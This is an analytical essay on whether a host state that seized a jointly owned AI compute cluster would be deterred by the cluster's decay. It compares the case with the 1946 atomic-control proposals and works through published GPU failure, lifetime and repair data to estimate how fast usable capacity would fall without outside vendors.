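# Would a seized AI cluster decay fast enough to deter its seizure? Dependence on outside chips, maintenance and power

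## The host-state problem and the idea of decay as a deterrent

An AI cluster is a large group of accelerators, chips specialized for AI computation, networked in one facility to work on a single job. Training a leading AI model takes such a cluster, and private companies own most of the big ones. Some people who study AI governance would prefer that several states jointly own the most important clusters, largely because they fear what one government could do with sole control of very capable AI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) details one such plan. Nine founding states would invest in a single project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can, and would spread the project's data centers across their territories.

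Each of those data centers would still be in some country, the host state, whose police and army can enter the building regardless of who owns it. Joint ownership determines who votes on how the machines are used and who shares the income. If the host state seizes a data center, taking physical control against the other owners' will, those owners lose the machines and keep only a legal claim.

A host state may not need soldiers to interfere with a cluster. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from the Brookings Institution, treats local jurisdiction as a risk in itself because governments may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or alter its operations. The issue has become more practical since May 2025, when the United States announced agreements to build frontier data centers in the United Arab Emirates and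 Saudi Arabia.

### Balance, the remedy of 1946

Atomic energy raised the same problem. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer et al., 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The Authority would own and run every activity the report classed as dangerous, including uranium mines, enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium.

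The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants by force against the host country. They thought a United Nations guard might be desirable, but "little more than a token". They relied mainly on balancing plants and stockpiles among nations. The Authority's charter would fix the locations, giving strategic considerations priority over the local need for electricity. If one nation seized the plants on its soil, other nations would have similar plants on theirs and need not fall behind. A seizure would also give them unmistakable warning. The consultants estimated that the seizing nation would need "a year or more" to make enough weapons to influence a war, and the others could use that time to prepare.

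Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. It kept the idea of spreading plants around the world but put more weight on punishment. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) listed the seizure of a plant among the offences that should bring immediate and certain penalties, with no veto to protect the offender. It also gave a shorter timetable, in which a nation that seized a working plant might have a bomb in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposals and the negotiations lapsed in 1949, so the balance was never tested.

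Balance carries over poorly to AI clusters. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would host half of the project's computing power, and the eight other founders would host the rest, about 6 percent each if they divided it equally. If the United States seized its share, it would gain as much computing power as all the others combined could take in response. The plan has other protections against this, including shut-off switches that every founding government could use. Balance also would not preserve the joint project, because if every host responded to a seizure by taking the cluster on its own soil, the project would split into rival national programs, the outcome its owners had hoped to avoid.

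### Denaturing, the nearest thing to built-in decay

The 1946 consultants had a supplementary safeguard that is more relevant to decay. They claimed that uranium-235 and plutonium, the two bomb materials, could be "denatured" by adding a substance that would leave them fit for power reactors but unfit for any effective bomb that the consultants knew how to make. A seizer would have to remove the additive, which required complex installations and considerable engineering skill. Barnard and colleagues estimated that it would take "some two or three years" to go from diverting material from a power reactor running on denatured fuel to having a small number of weapons. The estimate of a year or more quoted above applied to the Authority's own, more dangerous plants.

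Time magazine called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report, but the scientists soon lowered expectations. On April 9, 1946, less than two weeks after publication, the State Department (1946) released a statement by twelve senior figures from the wartime bomb project, two of whom had helped write the report. They explained that the additive was an isotope, a form of the same element with a different atomic weight, so ordinary chemistry could not separate it. A state that had to build a separation plant and then process enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably need one to three years, while a state that already had such a plant would need only some months. The scientists thought it unwise to count on even one year unless others could be reasonably sure that no such plant existed. They added that no system of control could rely on denaturing alone. By June, Baruch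 was telling the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

The claim later proved wrong for plutonium. The proposed contaminant was plutonium-240, which splits spontaneously and gives off stray neutrons that can set off a bomb too early, but the bomb still explodes. Jones (2018), in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, traces the idea to 1944, when this isotope forced the Los Alamos laboratory to abandon its simplest design for a plutonium bomb. In 1970 J. Carson Mark, who headed the laboratory's theoretical division, warned that people had "dangerously exaggerated" the protection. In November 1976 Robert Selden of the Livermore weapons laboratory called the concept "fallacious" in an official briefing, and the following year the Department of Energy disclosed a successful 1962 test of a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium.

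Jones belonged to the research team that pressed the government on this point in 1976, so he is not a neutral historian of it, and he records that some nuclear-industry experts still consider such bombs impractical. The technical verdict does not depend on him, however. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium*, a 1994 study, a committee of specialists concluded that virtually any mixture of plutonium isotopes can make a weapon. Even if the chain reaction began at the worst possible moment, a simple design would yield one or a few kilotons. (Uranium is another matter. Fuel diluted with enough uranium-238 still has to go through an enrichment plant before it can serve in a bomb.)

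Anyone who hopes that a seized cluster would decay can learn from what went wrong. The 1946 estimate measured how long a seizer would need to remove the safeguard, but with plutonium the seizer could leave it in place and accept a less reliable bomb. The remaining delay came from other steps, chiefly extracting plutonium from radioactive spent fuel, and Jones reports an estimate of many months for a country without an extraction plant. Where the plutonium is already separated, he thinks a state could turn it into bomb cores within days or weeks.

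Misplaced faith in the safeguard also did harm. According to Jones, West Germany defended selling an extraction plant to Brazil in the 1970s by arguing that weapon-grade plutonium could contain no more than 2 percent plutonium-240, although the American standard at the time was 6 percent. Owners who are too confident that a seized cluster would decay might similarly build in places they would otherwise consider too risky.

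### What a cluster consists of

Whether a seized cluster would decay depends on its parts and who can replace them. Accelerators get most of the attention and account for much of the cost, but they are useless without much other equipment. The table lists the main parts and some typical suppliers.

| Part | What it does | Typical suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Perform the calculations | Nvidia, AMD and Google design them; TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of them |
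| High-bandwidth memory | Sits beside the processor and feeds it data | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Servers | Hold several accelerators, with ordinary processors, storage and fans or cold plates | Foxconn and Quanta (Taiwan), Dell and Supermicro (United States) |
| Network | Links thousands of servers through switches, cables and optical transceivers | Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista; transceiver makers in the United States and China |
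| Cooling | Carries heat away through pumps, chillers and pipes | Vertiv, Schneider Electric and many regional firms |
| Power equipment | Steps down and steadies the electricity, and covers short outages | Siemens Energy and Hitachi Energy for transformers, Caterpillar and Cummins for generators |
| Firmware | Low-level software stored on each device, which the device needs in order to start and run | The designer of the chip or the maker of the server |
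| Management software | Assigns work, detects faults and restarts failed jobs | Chip designers, open-source projects, the operator's own engineers |
| Staff | Swap parts, trace faults and keep jobs running | The operator, local contractors, visiting engineers from the vendors |

When an accelerator burns out, the cluster loses a small fraction of its computing power, and the other accelerators can usually carry on after someone has removed the failed one from the job. A failed transformer or cooling plant can stop a whole hall at once. Brookings makes this point about attacks from outside. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data center facilities in the Middle East, and the damage included lost power and water damage from the fire-suppression systems as well as broken structures.

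Some parts are also harder to replace than others. A competent industrial state can probably find a pump or a diesel generator, but it cannot make a leading accelerator, because few factories can, and those depend on lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Forethought suggests that the states in this supply chain could threaten to withhold chips and lithography machines from the United States, but as a way to bargain it into the project before there is anything to seize. An embargo of that kind would block future chips but would not affect those already in the cluster until they started to break.

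### The argument in five premises

The claim that dependence would deter a seizure rests on five premises.

1. The cluster needs inputs from outside the host state: replacement chips, repairs, software support, specialist staff or electricity.
2. After a seizure, the suppliers would withhold these inputs. This is the cut-off.
3. The cluster's usefulness would then fall.
4. It would fall before the seizer had got what it wanted.
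5. The seizer would know all this in advance.

The argument depends on every premise being true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all of them were true would be about one in three. The 80 percent figure is invented to illustrate how the argument can be unlikely to hold even if each step sounds plausible.

A government that plans a seizure can reduce its dependence on outside help beforehand by training technicians, stockpiling spare parts and building its own power station. The 1946 scientists recognized this too when they made their estimate depend on whether a separation plant already existed.

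Suppliers might also not go through with a cut-off, because it would ruin a machine that the owners hope to get back and may depend on for current work. Brookings warns that if enough American computing moves abroad, the host states will gain leverage over the United States. An owner who depends on the seized cluster may prefer to negotiate. Even if suppliers did cut off the host state, they do not control every route for replacement chips, since accelerators such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle.

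A fall in usefulness can mean three different things. An interruption stops a computing job, but the hardware may be working again within minutes. A permanent failure removes a part until someone repairs or replaces it, which lowers usable capacity, the share of the original computing power that still works. In relative decline, the cluster falls behind because the leading clusters elsewhere keep growing, even if all its own chips work perfectly. Relative decline will matter a great deal to a seizer that wants to stay among the leading AI powers, but it may not matter at all to one that wants to run a stolen model for its own police.

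The comparison with 1946 is least comforting on timing. A state that seized an atomic plant would have had to wait a year or more for a bomb, and other states could have acted in the meantime. A seized cluster may be most useful on the first day, if it starts up without the owners' help, and decay reduces only its later usefulness. A government that wanted three months of computing to finish training a model already well advanced would hardly consider decay over three years. And a host that seizes the cluster merely to deprive the other owners of it loses nothing when it breaks down.

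For decay to deter a seizure, the seizer must also foresee the loss. Publishing the details of a safeguard makes it more believable but also helps an adversary plan around it. The 1946 consultants could not name the denaturant, and the government did not officially disclose the trouble with plutonium-240 until 1961, so outsiders had to take the safeguard on trust. Ordinary wear doesn't require such disclosure, since any experienced operator can measure it.

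### Neglect and design

Decay can come from neglect or from design, and the two behave differently as deterrents.

Any complicated machine decays from neglect when nobody supplies it. Chips and power supplies wear out, software faults go unrepaired and the people who understood the system leave. The owners need not have installed anything in advance, but they cannot choose the speed of decay. The seizer can slow it by running the machines more gently, using stored spares or resorting to cannibalization, which means taking working parts from some machines to keep others going. The cluster would probably decay gradually, at a pace that depends partly on the seizer's skill.

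Designed decay comes from a feature that makers build into equipment so that it stops or weakens without the owners' continued consent. For AI chips, the main example is an expiring licence, a signed permission that lets the chip run for a set time or amount of work. The chip stops or slows unless the owners renew the licence. Denaturing also counts as designed decay, since the obstacle was meant to be built into the material. Design is attractive because the owners can set the interval between renewals. If it were short enough, and the mechanism held, the seizer would be closer to the situation of 1946, with a machine it could not use until it had solved a hard technical problem.

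A state that defeats the licence has defeated it on every chip of the same design, perhaps permanently, whereas a state that neglects its cluster faces thousands of small failures for as long as it runs the machines. The host must also agree to the licence feature and accept the risk that the owners will use it in a lesser quarrel or that it will misfire in ordinary service. Decay through neglect doesn't require the host's consent, so its speed sets the minimum deterrent that the owners of any cluster can count on.

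## How fast accelerators fail when none are replaced

In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) estimate that a training job on that many GPUs, the most common kind of accelerator, fails every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. If each failure destroyed a server with eight GPUs, a seized cluster of that size would run out of servers in about five months without replacements.

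All 80 failures were interruptions, but only some were permanent, so the total can't be used to estimate decay. That estimate requires the number of permanent failures, which operators rarely publish.

### Why large jobs stop so often

In synchronous training, the usual method, all the GPUs exchange results at the end of each step, so if one GPU stops, the others have to wait. The risk of a stop therefore grows with the number of parts, even if each part is durable. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for large clusters, illustrates this with network links that last five years on average. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, the first job failure would probably come in less than half an hour (five years, or about 43,800 hours, divided by 100,000 links is 26 minutes). Yet if nobody replaced any links, about 95 percent would still work after 90 days.

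*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) sorts failures by what it takes to get the hardware working again. In a "hardware-operable" failure, a program crashes or hangs but can restart on the same GPUs without a reset, repair or replacement. Examples include a memory error that the chip manages to contain and a network link that drops out briefly. The paper calls every other failure "fatal", which is misleading because some of them require only a GPU reset.

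The share of failures that are harmless varies widely between two sets of data. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large jobs at the Chinese company ByteDance, while a study of a 256-GPU system put the share of harmless failures at 73 percent. The other 77 percent of the ByteDance failures did not necessarily destroy anything. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) attributes 46 percent of the maintenance tickets from another ByteDance cluster, with more than 1,000 GPUs, to software, 41 percent to hardware and 13 percent to the building or its environment.

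### Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues also record in detail what interrupted a training job that Meta ran repeatedly on about 32,000 GPUs. The job averaged 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or about nine a day in total if each server held the usual eight GPUs. They attribute 78 percent of the interruptions to hardware.

| Cause of interruption | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
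| High-bandwidth memory on the GPU | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on PCIe, the connection between components inside a server | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in the software that passes data between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
| Faulty GPU computation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Server maintenance | 42 | 6.2% |
| Faults in the operating system's core | 39 | 5.8% |
| System reboots | 38 | 5.6% |
| Numerical errors and silent data corruption | 37 | 5.5% |
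| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Solid-state drives | 30 | 4.4% |
| All others, including two cooling faults | 20 | 2.9% |

The rows that plainly name a piece of hardware, plus the row for corrupted data, add up to about 65 percent, so the 78 percent must also include some of the timeouts, reboots or operating-system faults.

An interruption caused by hardware also doesn't mean that a part died. Rebooting usually cured the operating-system faults, some of which may have started in hardware. The 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong answers without warning, came from only seven servers, so counting one lost server per interruption would overstate the number about fivefold. Faulty servers that automation removed from the job may also have returned after repair.

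Despite interruptions, this job spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. The share of time lost grows quickly with size because larger jobs fail more often and take longer to restart. Salpekar and colleagues found that just reopening the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. A full recovery at the larger scale took up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute recovery each time, only 44 percent of the time would go to useful work.

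Their remedy is to divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, called replicas, that each hold a full copy of the model and train it on different data. The groups combine their results at the end of every step. When a GPU fails, its group drops out and restarts while the others keep training. The returning group fetches the latest saved state from other groups and contributes nothing to one step, after which all the copies match again. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised effective training time to 80 percent. The evidence that the method does not harm the finished model is weaker, since it comes from experiments with 256 GPUs.

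Kim and colleagues speed up recovery in a different way. Their system keeps the model's working state on the surviving hardware, where a standby process can pick it up after a crash. On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, recovery was 3.6 to 6.5 times faster than with the best existing methods. In a simulation of 131,072 GPUs, the system kept productive time above 95 percent with a failure every ten minutes, but that result applies only to failures that leave the hardware usable.

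Meta's figures are inconsistent. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would stop about every 50 minutes, not every 18. The 18-minute figure implies a rate 2.8 times higher. Salpekar and colleagues describe that figure as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. The larger cluster's extra network equipment might explain part of the gap. An estimate of decay based on Meta's figures will depend heavily on which one is used.

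The owners were losing this time before the seizure too, which matters for deterrence. A cluster that spends 20 percent of its time on recovery under its owners will spend about the same under a seizer who can run the same software, and that share does not grow from month to month. A seizer without that software can run smaller jobs, or use the machines to answer requests with a finished model, which doesn't require all of them to work in step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a deployment in which the system responded to failures in that kind of work by moving it to healthy machines, while a failure in training forced the whole training job to restart.

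### Where the 9 percent a year comes from

The most quoted failure rate for modern GPUs comes from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model in 2024. Over 54 days on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. It traced 148 of them to the GPUs or the direct links between them, and another 72 to the GPUs' memory.

In the Tom's Hardware article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, Shilov converted these numbers into an annual failure rate of around 9 percent. The article doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. The two categories total 220 events in 54 days, or 1.34 per 100 GPUs, and multiplying by 365/54 gives an annual rate of 9.1 percent. Shilov then tripled the annual rate to predict that about 27 percent of GPUs would fail within three years.

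The 9 percent figure would be a replacement rate only if each of the 220 events had ruined a different GPU. Some GPUs may have caused several interruptions, as the seven servers did in Meta's later job, and others needed only a restart, so in that respect the figure is too high. But it leaves out the power supplies, circuit boards and network adapters whose failure can put a healthy GPU out of use, and any chip that failed while it was not part of the job. It is a reasonable rough estimate of the share of GPUs that cause trouble in a year, but it does not measure how many fail permanently.

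The 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 record work out at about 3.8 per 1,000 servers a day, against 2.3 in the later job. Salpekar and colleagues explain that faulty GPU computation fell from the leading cause of interruptions to the fourth after Meta worked on specific faults and isolated malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. A skilled operator can evidently lower the rate of interruptions without better chips.

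### Errors at Delta and crashes at IBM

Delta, a system at the University of Illinois, has one of the longest published records of GPU errors. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), Cui, Ranjan and colleagues analyzed 855 days of logs from Delta's 1,168 GPUs. They deliberately counted errors rather than underlying faults, so their figures cannot be used to calculate how fast GPUs were lost. For instance, errors on the links between GPUs occurred every 6.9 hours on average across the system, but in about a third of cases the job finished anyway.

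The typical damage was lost time. In one incident, an error in a GPU's control processor made the GPU unusable for 23 hours, while operators let the server's other jobs finish and then rebooted the server. With staff replacing GPUs that kept failing, each GPU server was available 99.5 percent of the time, which is about seven minutes of downtime a day. Cui and colleagues also projected that large jobs would need 5 to 20 percent more machines than they use at any moment. The extra machines cover temporary absences, so this margin does not measure how many machines fail permanently.

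Failure rates from one system are also a poor guide to those of another. Delta's GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of its GPU hardware, whereas memory was the leading cause of interruptions in Meta's recent job. Most of Delta's data came from chips older than the H100. Kim and colleagues cite a production study in which each H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as each of the older A100s, possibly because it has more memory.

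IBM's figures come closer to measuring permanent loss. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (Gershon, Seelam and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster called Vela, whose servers each held eight A100s. Over two years, an average of about 2 percent of its servers crashed each month, and as many as 5 percent in the worst case. The main cause was failure of the baseboard that holds the GPUs, followed by failures of the links and switches between the GPUs. IBM had to take these servers out of the cluster, and the vendor repaired or replaced most of them. Without the vendor, many would presumably have stayed out.

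Later papers have changed the meaning of these percentages. *ReviveMoE* (2026), for example, cites them as "hardware failure rates of 2-5% per month", which turns an average and a worst case into a normal range and omits that IBM was counting crashed servers. A server crash does not mean that all eight GPUs have died. Sometimes the cause was a memory module that IBM's own staff could swap, and a broken baseboard may still carry working GPUs. But IBM separately counted GPU failures that did not crash the server, so the 2 percent misses some real losses. That figure is still the best published proxy for a cluster that has lost its vendors, because IBM usually could not make the most important repairs to these servers alone.

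### How long GPUs last

If GPUs wore out within a couple of years, cutting off replacements would disable a seized cluster regardless of the rate of random failures. Shilov's article, the main source for the belief that they do, reports an investor's claim that GPUs in heavy use last one or two years, three at most. The investor, who posts under the name Tech Fund, attributed the claim to an unnamed AI architect at Google's parent company. Shilov could not verify the architect's identity but thought the claim had merit because each of these chips gives off 700 watts or more.

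Goedecke's blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the quotation to what looks like a paid interview for investors, in which confident answers earn the interviewee more work. The counter-evidence includes Google's claim to have eight-year-old AI chips running at full load. In February 2026, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business also said it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Goedecke admits that executives' statements also deserve caution, and that Amazon might have been swapping in unused A100s from a backlog.

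The disagreement is partly about what "life" means. A company may scrap a working GPU after three years because a newer one does more work with the same electricity. A seizer that cannot buy newer GPUs will keep the old ones running as long as they work. Industry accounting lifetimes and replacement schedules are therefore poor evidence of how fast a seized cluster would decay.

The best evidence on physical lifetimes comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory operated from 2012 to 2019. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 100,000 GPU-years of service. As Goedecke reads its survival curves, over 95 percent of the GPUs at the bottom of each cabinet, the coolest part, lasted three years. After six years, survival within those bottom sections ranged from above 90 percent to a little over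 60 percent, depending on how high a GPU sat.

Titan's history as a whole is less reassuring. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that the machine at first failed about once a week, when its operators had expected a failure a day. Failures started rising in July 2015, and at their peak Titan lost an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. Investigators found a manufacturing fault in the cards that held the GPUs, but the chips themselves were sound. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says the fault was silver sulfide corrosion of a resistor. Heat made the corrosion worse, and GPUs near the top of a cabinet failed sooner and more often.

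By then Nvidia had stopped making the part, so Titan's operators briefly faced a problem like the one a seizer would face if cut off from new chips. They could not replace every GPU, and Nvidia used each GPU's age, location and heat exposure to predict which would fail next. Suppliers eventually found or made 9,500 replacement GPUs, enough for about half the machine. In 2018, Zimmer and colleagues modelled failures at five nodes a day among the remaining 9,188 old GPUs and one a day among the 9,500 new ones. At that rate, about 18 percent of the old GPUs would fail in a year.

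*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) examined 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge had installed before 2016, of which 4,220, or 22 percent, failed. The rest had not failed when their records ended, but Oak Ridge had presumably removed many of them as a precaution, so more than 22 percent might have failed if none had been replaced. Both main types of failure peaked when the GPUs were around 3.5 years old, and one of them peaked again later.

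Titan is therefore evidence against a general three-year limit, but it also shows that one cheap component can disable thousands of otherwise working chips. Its GPUs were air-cooled models with 6 gigabytes of memory, very different from the hardware in a modern AI cluster, so modern GPUs can't be expected to fail at the same ages or from the same fault.

### Usable capacity over time

A simple formula turns a failure rate into an estimate of usable capacity:

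C(t) = exp(−λt)

Here t is the time since the cut-off, and λ (lambda) is the rate at which working units fail permanently. C starts at 1. The cluster loses the same fraction of its remaining capacity each month, so the absolute loss gets smaller over time. The half-life, the time until half the capacity has gone, is 0.693/λ.

The formula is correct only under strong assumptions. Every unit must have the same risk of failure, whatever its age or position, and one failure must not make another more likely. There must be no repairs or replacements, and the operator must be able to use all the surviving units fully, which requires power, cooling and the network to keep working.

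If 2 percent of servers fail permanently each month, λ is −ln(0.98), or 0.0202 a month. After 12 months, C is exp(−0.242), or 0.785, so the cluster has lost about 22 percent of its servers. The table applies the same method to the published figures, treating each as if it measured permanent loss. For Llama 3, λ is the 220 events divided by the GPU-days, or 0.091 a year. The last row assumes that every hardware interruption in Meta's 32,000-GPU job destroyed a whole server, so λ is 78 percent of 2.3 per 1,000 servers, or 0.0018 a day.

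| Assumed permanent loss | Lost after 90 days | Lost after one year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% of GPUs a year, from Llama 3 as Shilov annualized it | 2% | 9% | 7.6 years |
| 2% of servers a month, the average crash rate of Gershon and colleagues | 6% | 22% | 34 months |
| 5% of servers a month, their worst case | 14% | 46% | 13.5 months |
| Every hardware interruption counted by Salpekar and colleagues destroys a server | 15% | 48% | About 13 months |

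The last row was meant as an extreme, and it is unrealistic because it counts servers that crash and reboot as destroyed. Under the same assumption, Meta's other figure gives much faster losses. If a cluster of 100,000 GPUs had a failure every 18 minutes and 78 percent of those failures each destroyed a server, it would lose 36 percent of its capacity in 90 days, half in about four and a half months, and 84 percent in a year.

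For a fairly new cluster with working power and cooling, the loss probably falls between the first two rows, at 2 to 6 percent in the first 90 days and 9 to 22 percent in the first year. IBM's 5 percent was a worst case, and IBM gives no indication that a cluster would sustain that rate month after month. Titan's worst rate of 12 nodes a day is also about 2 percent a month, which gives some independent support for the second row.

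At this rate, accelerators fail too slowly to stop a seizer that wants the cluster for a few months. The total computing it could obtain is a separate calculation that depends on how long it runs the machines. Spare parts and repairs would slow the decline further. To expect a much faster decline, the owners would have to identify a cause that the constant failure rate leaves out.

### Ageing, early faults and bad machines

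A constant λ cannot represent wear, which raises the failure rate over time. On Titan, failures rose from one GPU a week, equivalent to about 0.3 percent of the GPUs a year, to 12 nodes a day, equivalent to 23 percent a year. The comparison is rough because the early figure counted failed jobs, but the rate clearly rose many times over. When the rate changes, the exponent λt must be replaced by the accumulated risk, which is the sum of the daily rates since the cut-off. A seizer that took a machine like Titan when it was new might lose almost none of it for two years, then a fifth of it in the third. If it took the machine at three years old, the steep decline would begin at once.

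New clusters can fail often until their operators fix recurring faults. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a system of thousands of GPUs whose operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent by targeting such faults. *SIGMA* (2025) reports on a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators early in their service life. Between March and July 2025, better detection and recovery raised the longest time a large job ran without failing from 24 hours to 80. A host that seized a cluster in its first weeks would inherit these faults, perhaps without the engineers who knew how to trace them. But projecting the early failure rate forward for a year would greatly overestimate the decay, since losing 2 percent a day would leave almost no capacity.

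Failures also concentrate in a few bad machines. *AIReSim* (2026), a paper on simulating cluster reliability, cites studies in which systematic failures, which have a persistent cause, occur at rates orders of magnitude above random ones. The BlueLM operators found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair, and they kept such machines out of large jobs. When an operator removes the worst machines first, the rest fail less often than the original average, so the cluster decays more slowly than the formula predicts.

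Some machines slow down without failing. In one job at IBM on 768 GPUs, a faulty power card in one server made it throttle, and the whole job ran almost three times slower. The formula would count that server as working. The slowdown was far worse than losing one server out of 96, but it ended once the team found and removed the machine.

### Blackwell servers and racks

Field data on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100, are still sparse. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 Blackwell GPUs in 63 servers, on which a group of companies trained a large language model in 2025. The operators recorded 17 failures over 55 days, or about 4.9 per 1,000 servers a day. This is roughly twice the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, but 17 failures are too few to show that Blackwell is less reliable, and early software for the new chips also had compatibility problems.

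Ten of the 17 failures in Lablup's data had an error code that identified the problem, and replacement was not the prescribed first step for any of them. The prescribed response to five faults in the links between GPUs and one in a control processor was to reset the GPU, although a reset doesn't always cure a fault. Two GPUs that had disconnected from their servers required a reboot, and two memory errors that had been contained required only a restart of the program. The other seven failures included unreachable machines and slow ones. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job.

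These were conventional eight-GPU servers. Many newer Blackwell systems come as whole racks, which share more equipment. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes one, the GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs in 18 compute trays and 18 switch chips in another nine trays. Every GPU is linked to every switch chip, so if one switch chip fails, all 72 GPUs lose an eighteenth of their bandwidth to one another. A fault in the rack's cooling or power could idle all of them at once.

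The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists whole racks among the units that can fail, and it attributes most faults in the links between its GPUs to failed switches. Most server failures in that project came from power faults, which the provider fixed promptly. Automation resolved 89 of 99 recorded failures in one large deployment, but the report cautions that this figure measures recovery rather than how often failures happen. Neither the report nor Lablup gives a permanent failure rate for an NVL72 rack, and a rate from eight-GPU servers is a doubtful substitute.

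The formula can still account for shared equipment if λ for each GPU includes the risk that its server, rack or hall fails permanently. If shared parts in the rack added 3 percentage points (an invented figure) to an annual failure rate of 9 percent, λ would be 0.12 and the average loss in the first year would be 11 percent instead of 9. But the average doesn't show how unevenly losses occur. Across a thousand racks, they would still look fairly smooth. A cluster with four halls would lose a quarter of its capacity whenever one hall failed, and might go for years without losing a hall.

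### When a whole hall stops

In ordinary operation, network and cooling faults cause only a small share of interruptions. Switches and cables accounted for about 5 percent of the 678 interruptions in Meta's job, and cooling for two. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.051 percent of the switches that connect a rack to the network had a critical error or crash each month, or about 0.6 percent a year. Alibaba also connects each server to two of these switches, so the server stays online if one fails.

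Those low rates describe facilities with maintenance crews, duplicate equipment and suppliers on call. Cui and colleagues list eight system-wide outages on Delta in 855 days, none of them caused by a GPU. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from power fluctuations during a tornado. The staff got the system running again each time. A host that could not repair the same faults could not use its working accelerators until it found the parts or technicians, which might take a day or many months.

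## Running a cluster without its vendors: spares, repair and software support

In a well-run cluster, most failed servers return to service. Monitoring software detects the fault, stops assigning work to the machine and restarts the job on a healthy one. *AIReSim* describes the usual repair process, which starts with automated tests and fixes. If these don't solve the problem, a technician takes over. Manual repair takes longer and costs more but succeeds more often. Operators eventually retire a server that keeps failing.

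An operator's own technicians can't repair some faults, so the manufacturer has to supply a new part. Nvidia GPUs normally carry a three-year warranty, and the company usually replaces those that fail within it, according to industry sources in BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report. Warranty Week's *Discrete GPU Warranty Expenses* (2026) calculates from Nvidia's accounts that the company paid $894 million in warranty claims in 2025, up from $81 million in 2024, and held $8.2 billion in reserve for future claims. These totals give an idea of the service a seizer would lose, but they can't be converted into a number of failed GPUs, because higher sales and more expensive repairs explain part of the rise.

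Spare servers replace failed ones during repairs. According to SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator*, a tool for comparing the total cost of renting clusters, experienced cloud providers keep 2 to 6 percent of their servers ready as replacements. Without a ready spare, a job may have to wait for a repair, which typically takes hours or days.

The pool can be this small because repaired servers return to it. If ten servers a day need a two-day repair, about 20 are away at any time, and about 20 spares can cover for them indefinitely. One *AIReSim* simulation used hypothetical repair times of two hours for automated repair and two days for manual repair. In it, a working pool of 4,160 servers was enough for a job that needed 4,096, with another 200 that it could borrow from other jobs. But if one in five of the ten daily repairs needed a part that no longer arrived, two servers a day would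 never come back, and the 20 spares would be gone in ten days.

### What Microsoft's cluster gained from better repair

*SIGMA*, a paper on a Microsoft project, shows how much a cluster's usable capacity depends on how its operator handles failures. On a cluster of new accelerators in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the share of accelerator time available for work rose from 86.3 to 98.3 percent between March and July 2025. (The paper's monthly figures give 99.0 percent for June and 97.8 percent for July.) The paper attributes the gain to software that finds faulty machines sooner and tests every machine before a job can use it.

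When the software diagnosed a hardware failure it could not fix, it sent a repair ticket directly to Azure's engineering systems. Azure took the faulty machine out of service and moved the project's work to a healthy one, which then had to pass the same tests. By August, detecting a fault took about 35 minutes on average, down from 27 hours in March, and testing took four and a half hours, down from 29.

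The resulting five-hour turnaround excludes repair time because it assumes a replacement is available immediately. The project's engineers write that repair times depended mainly on when an outside party could service the accelerators. Better software could not shorten that wait. A seizer might copy the open-source software but would not get Azure's supply of healthy machines or the outside technicians.

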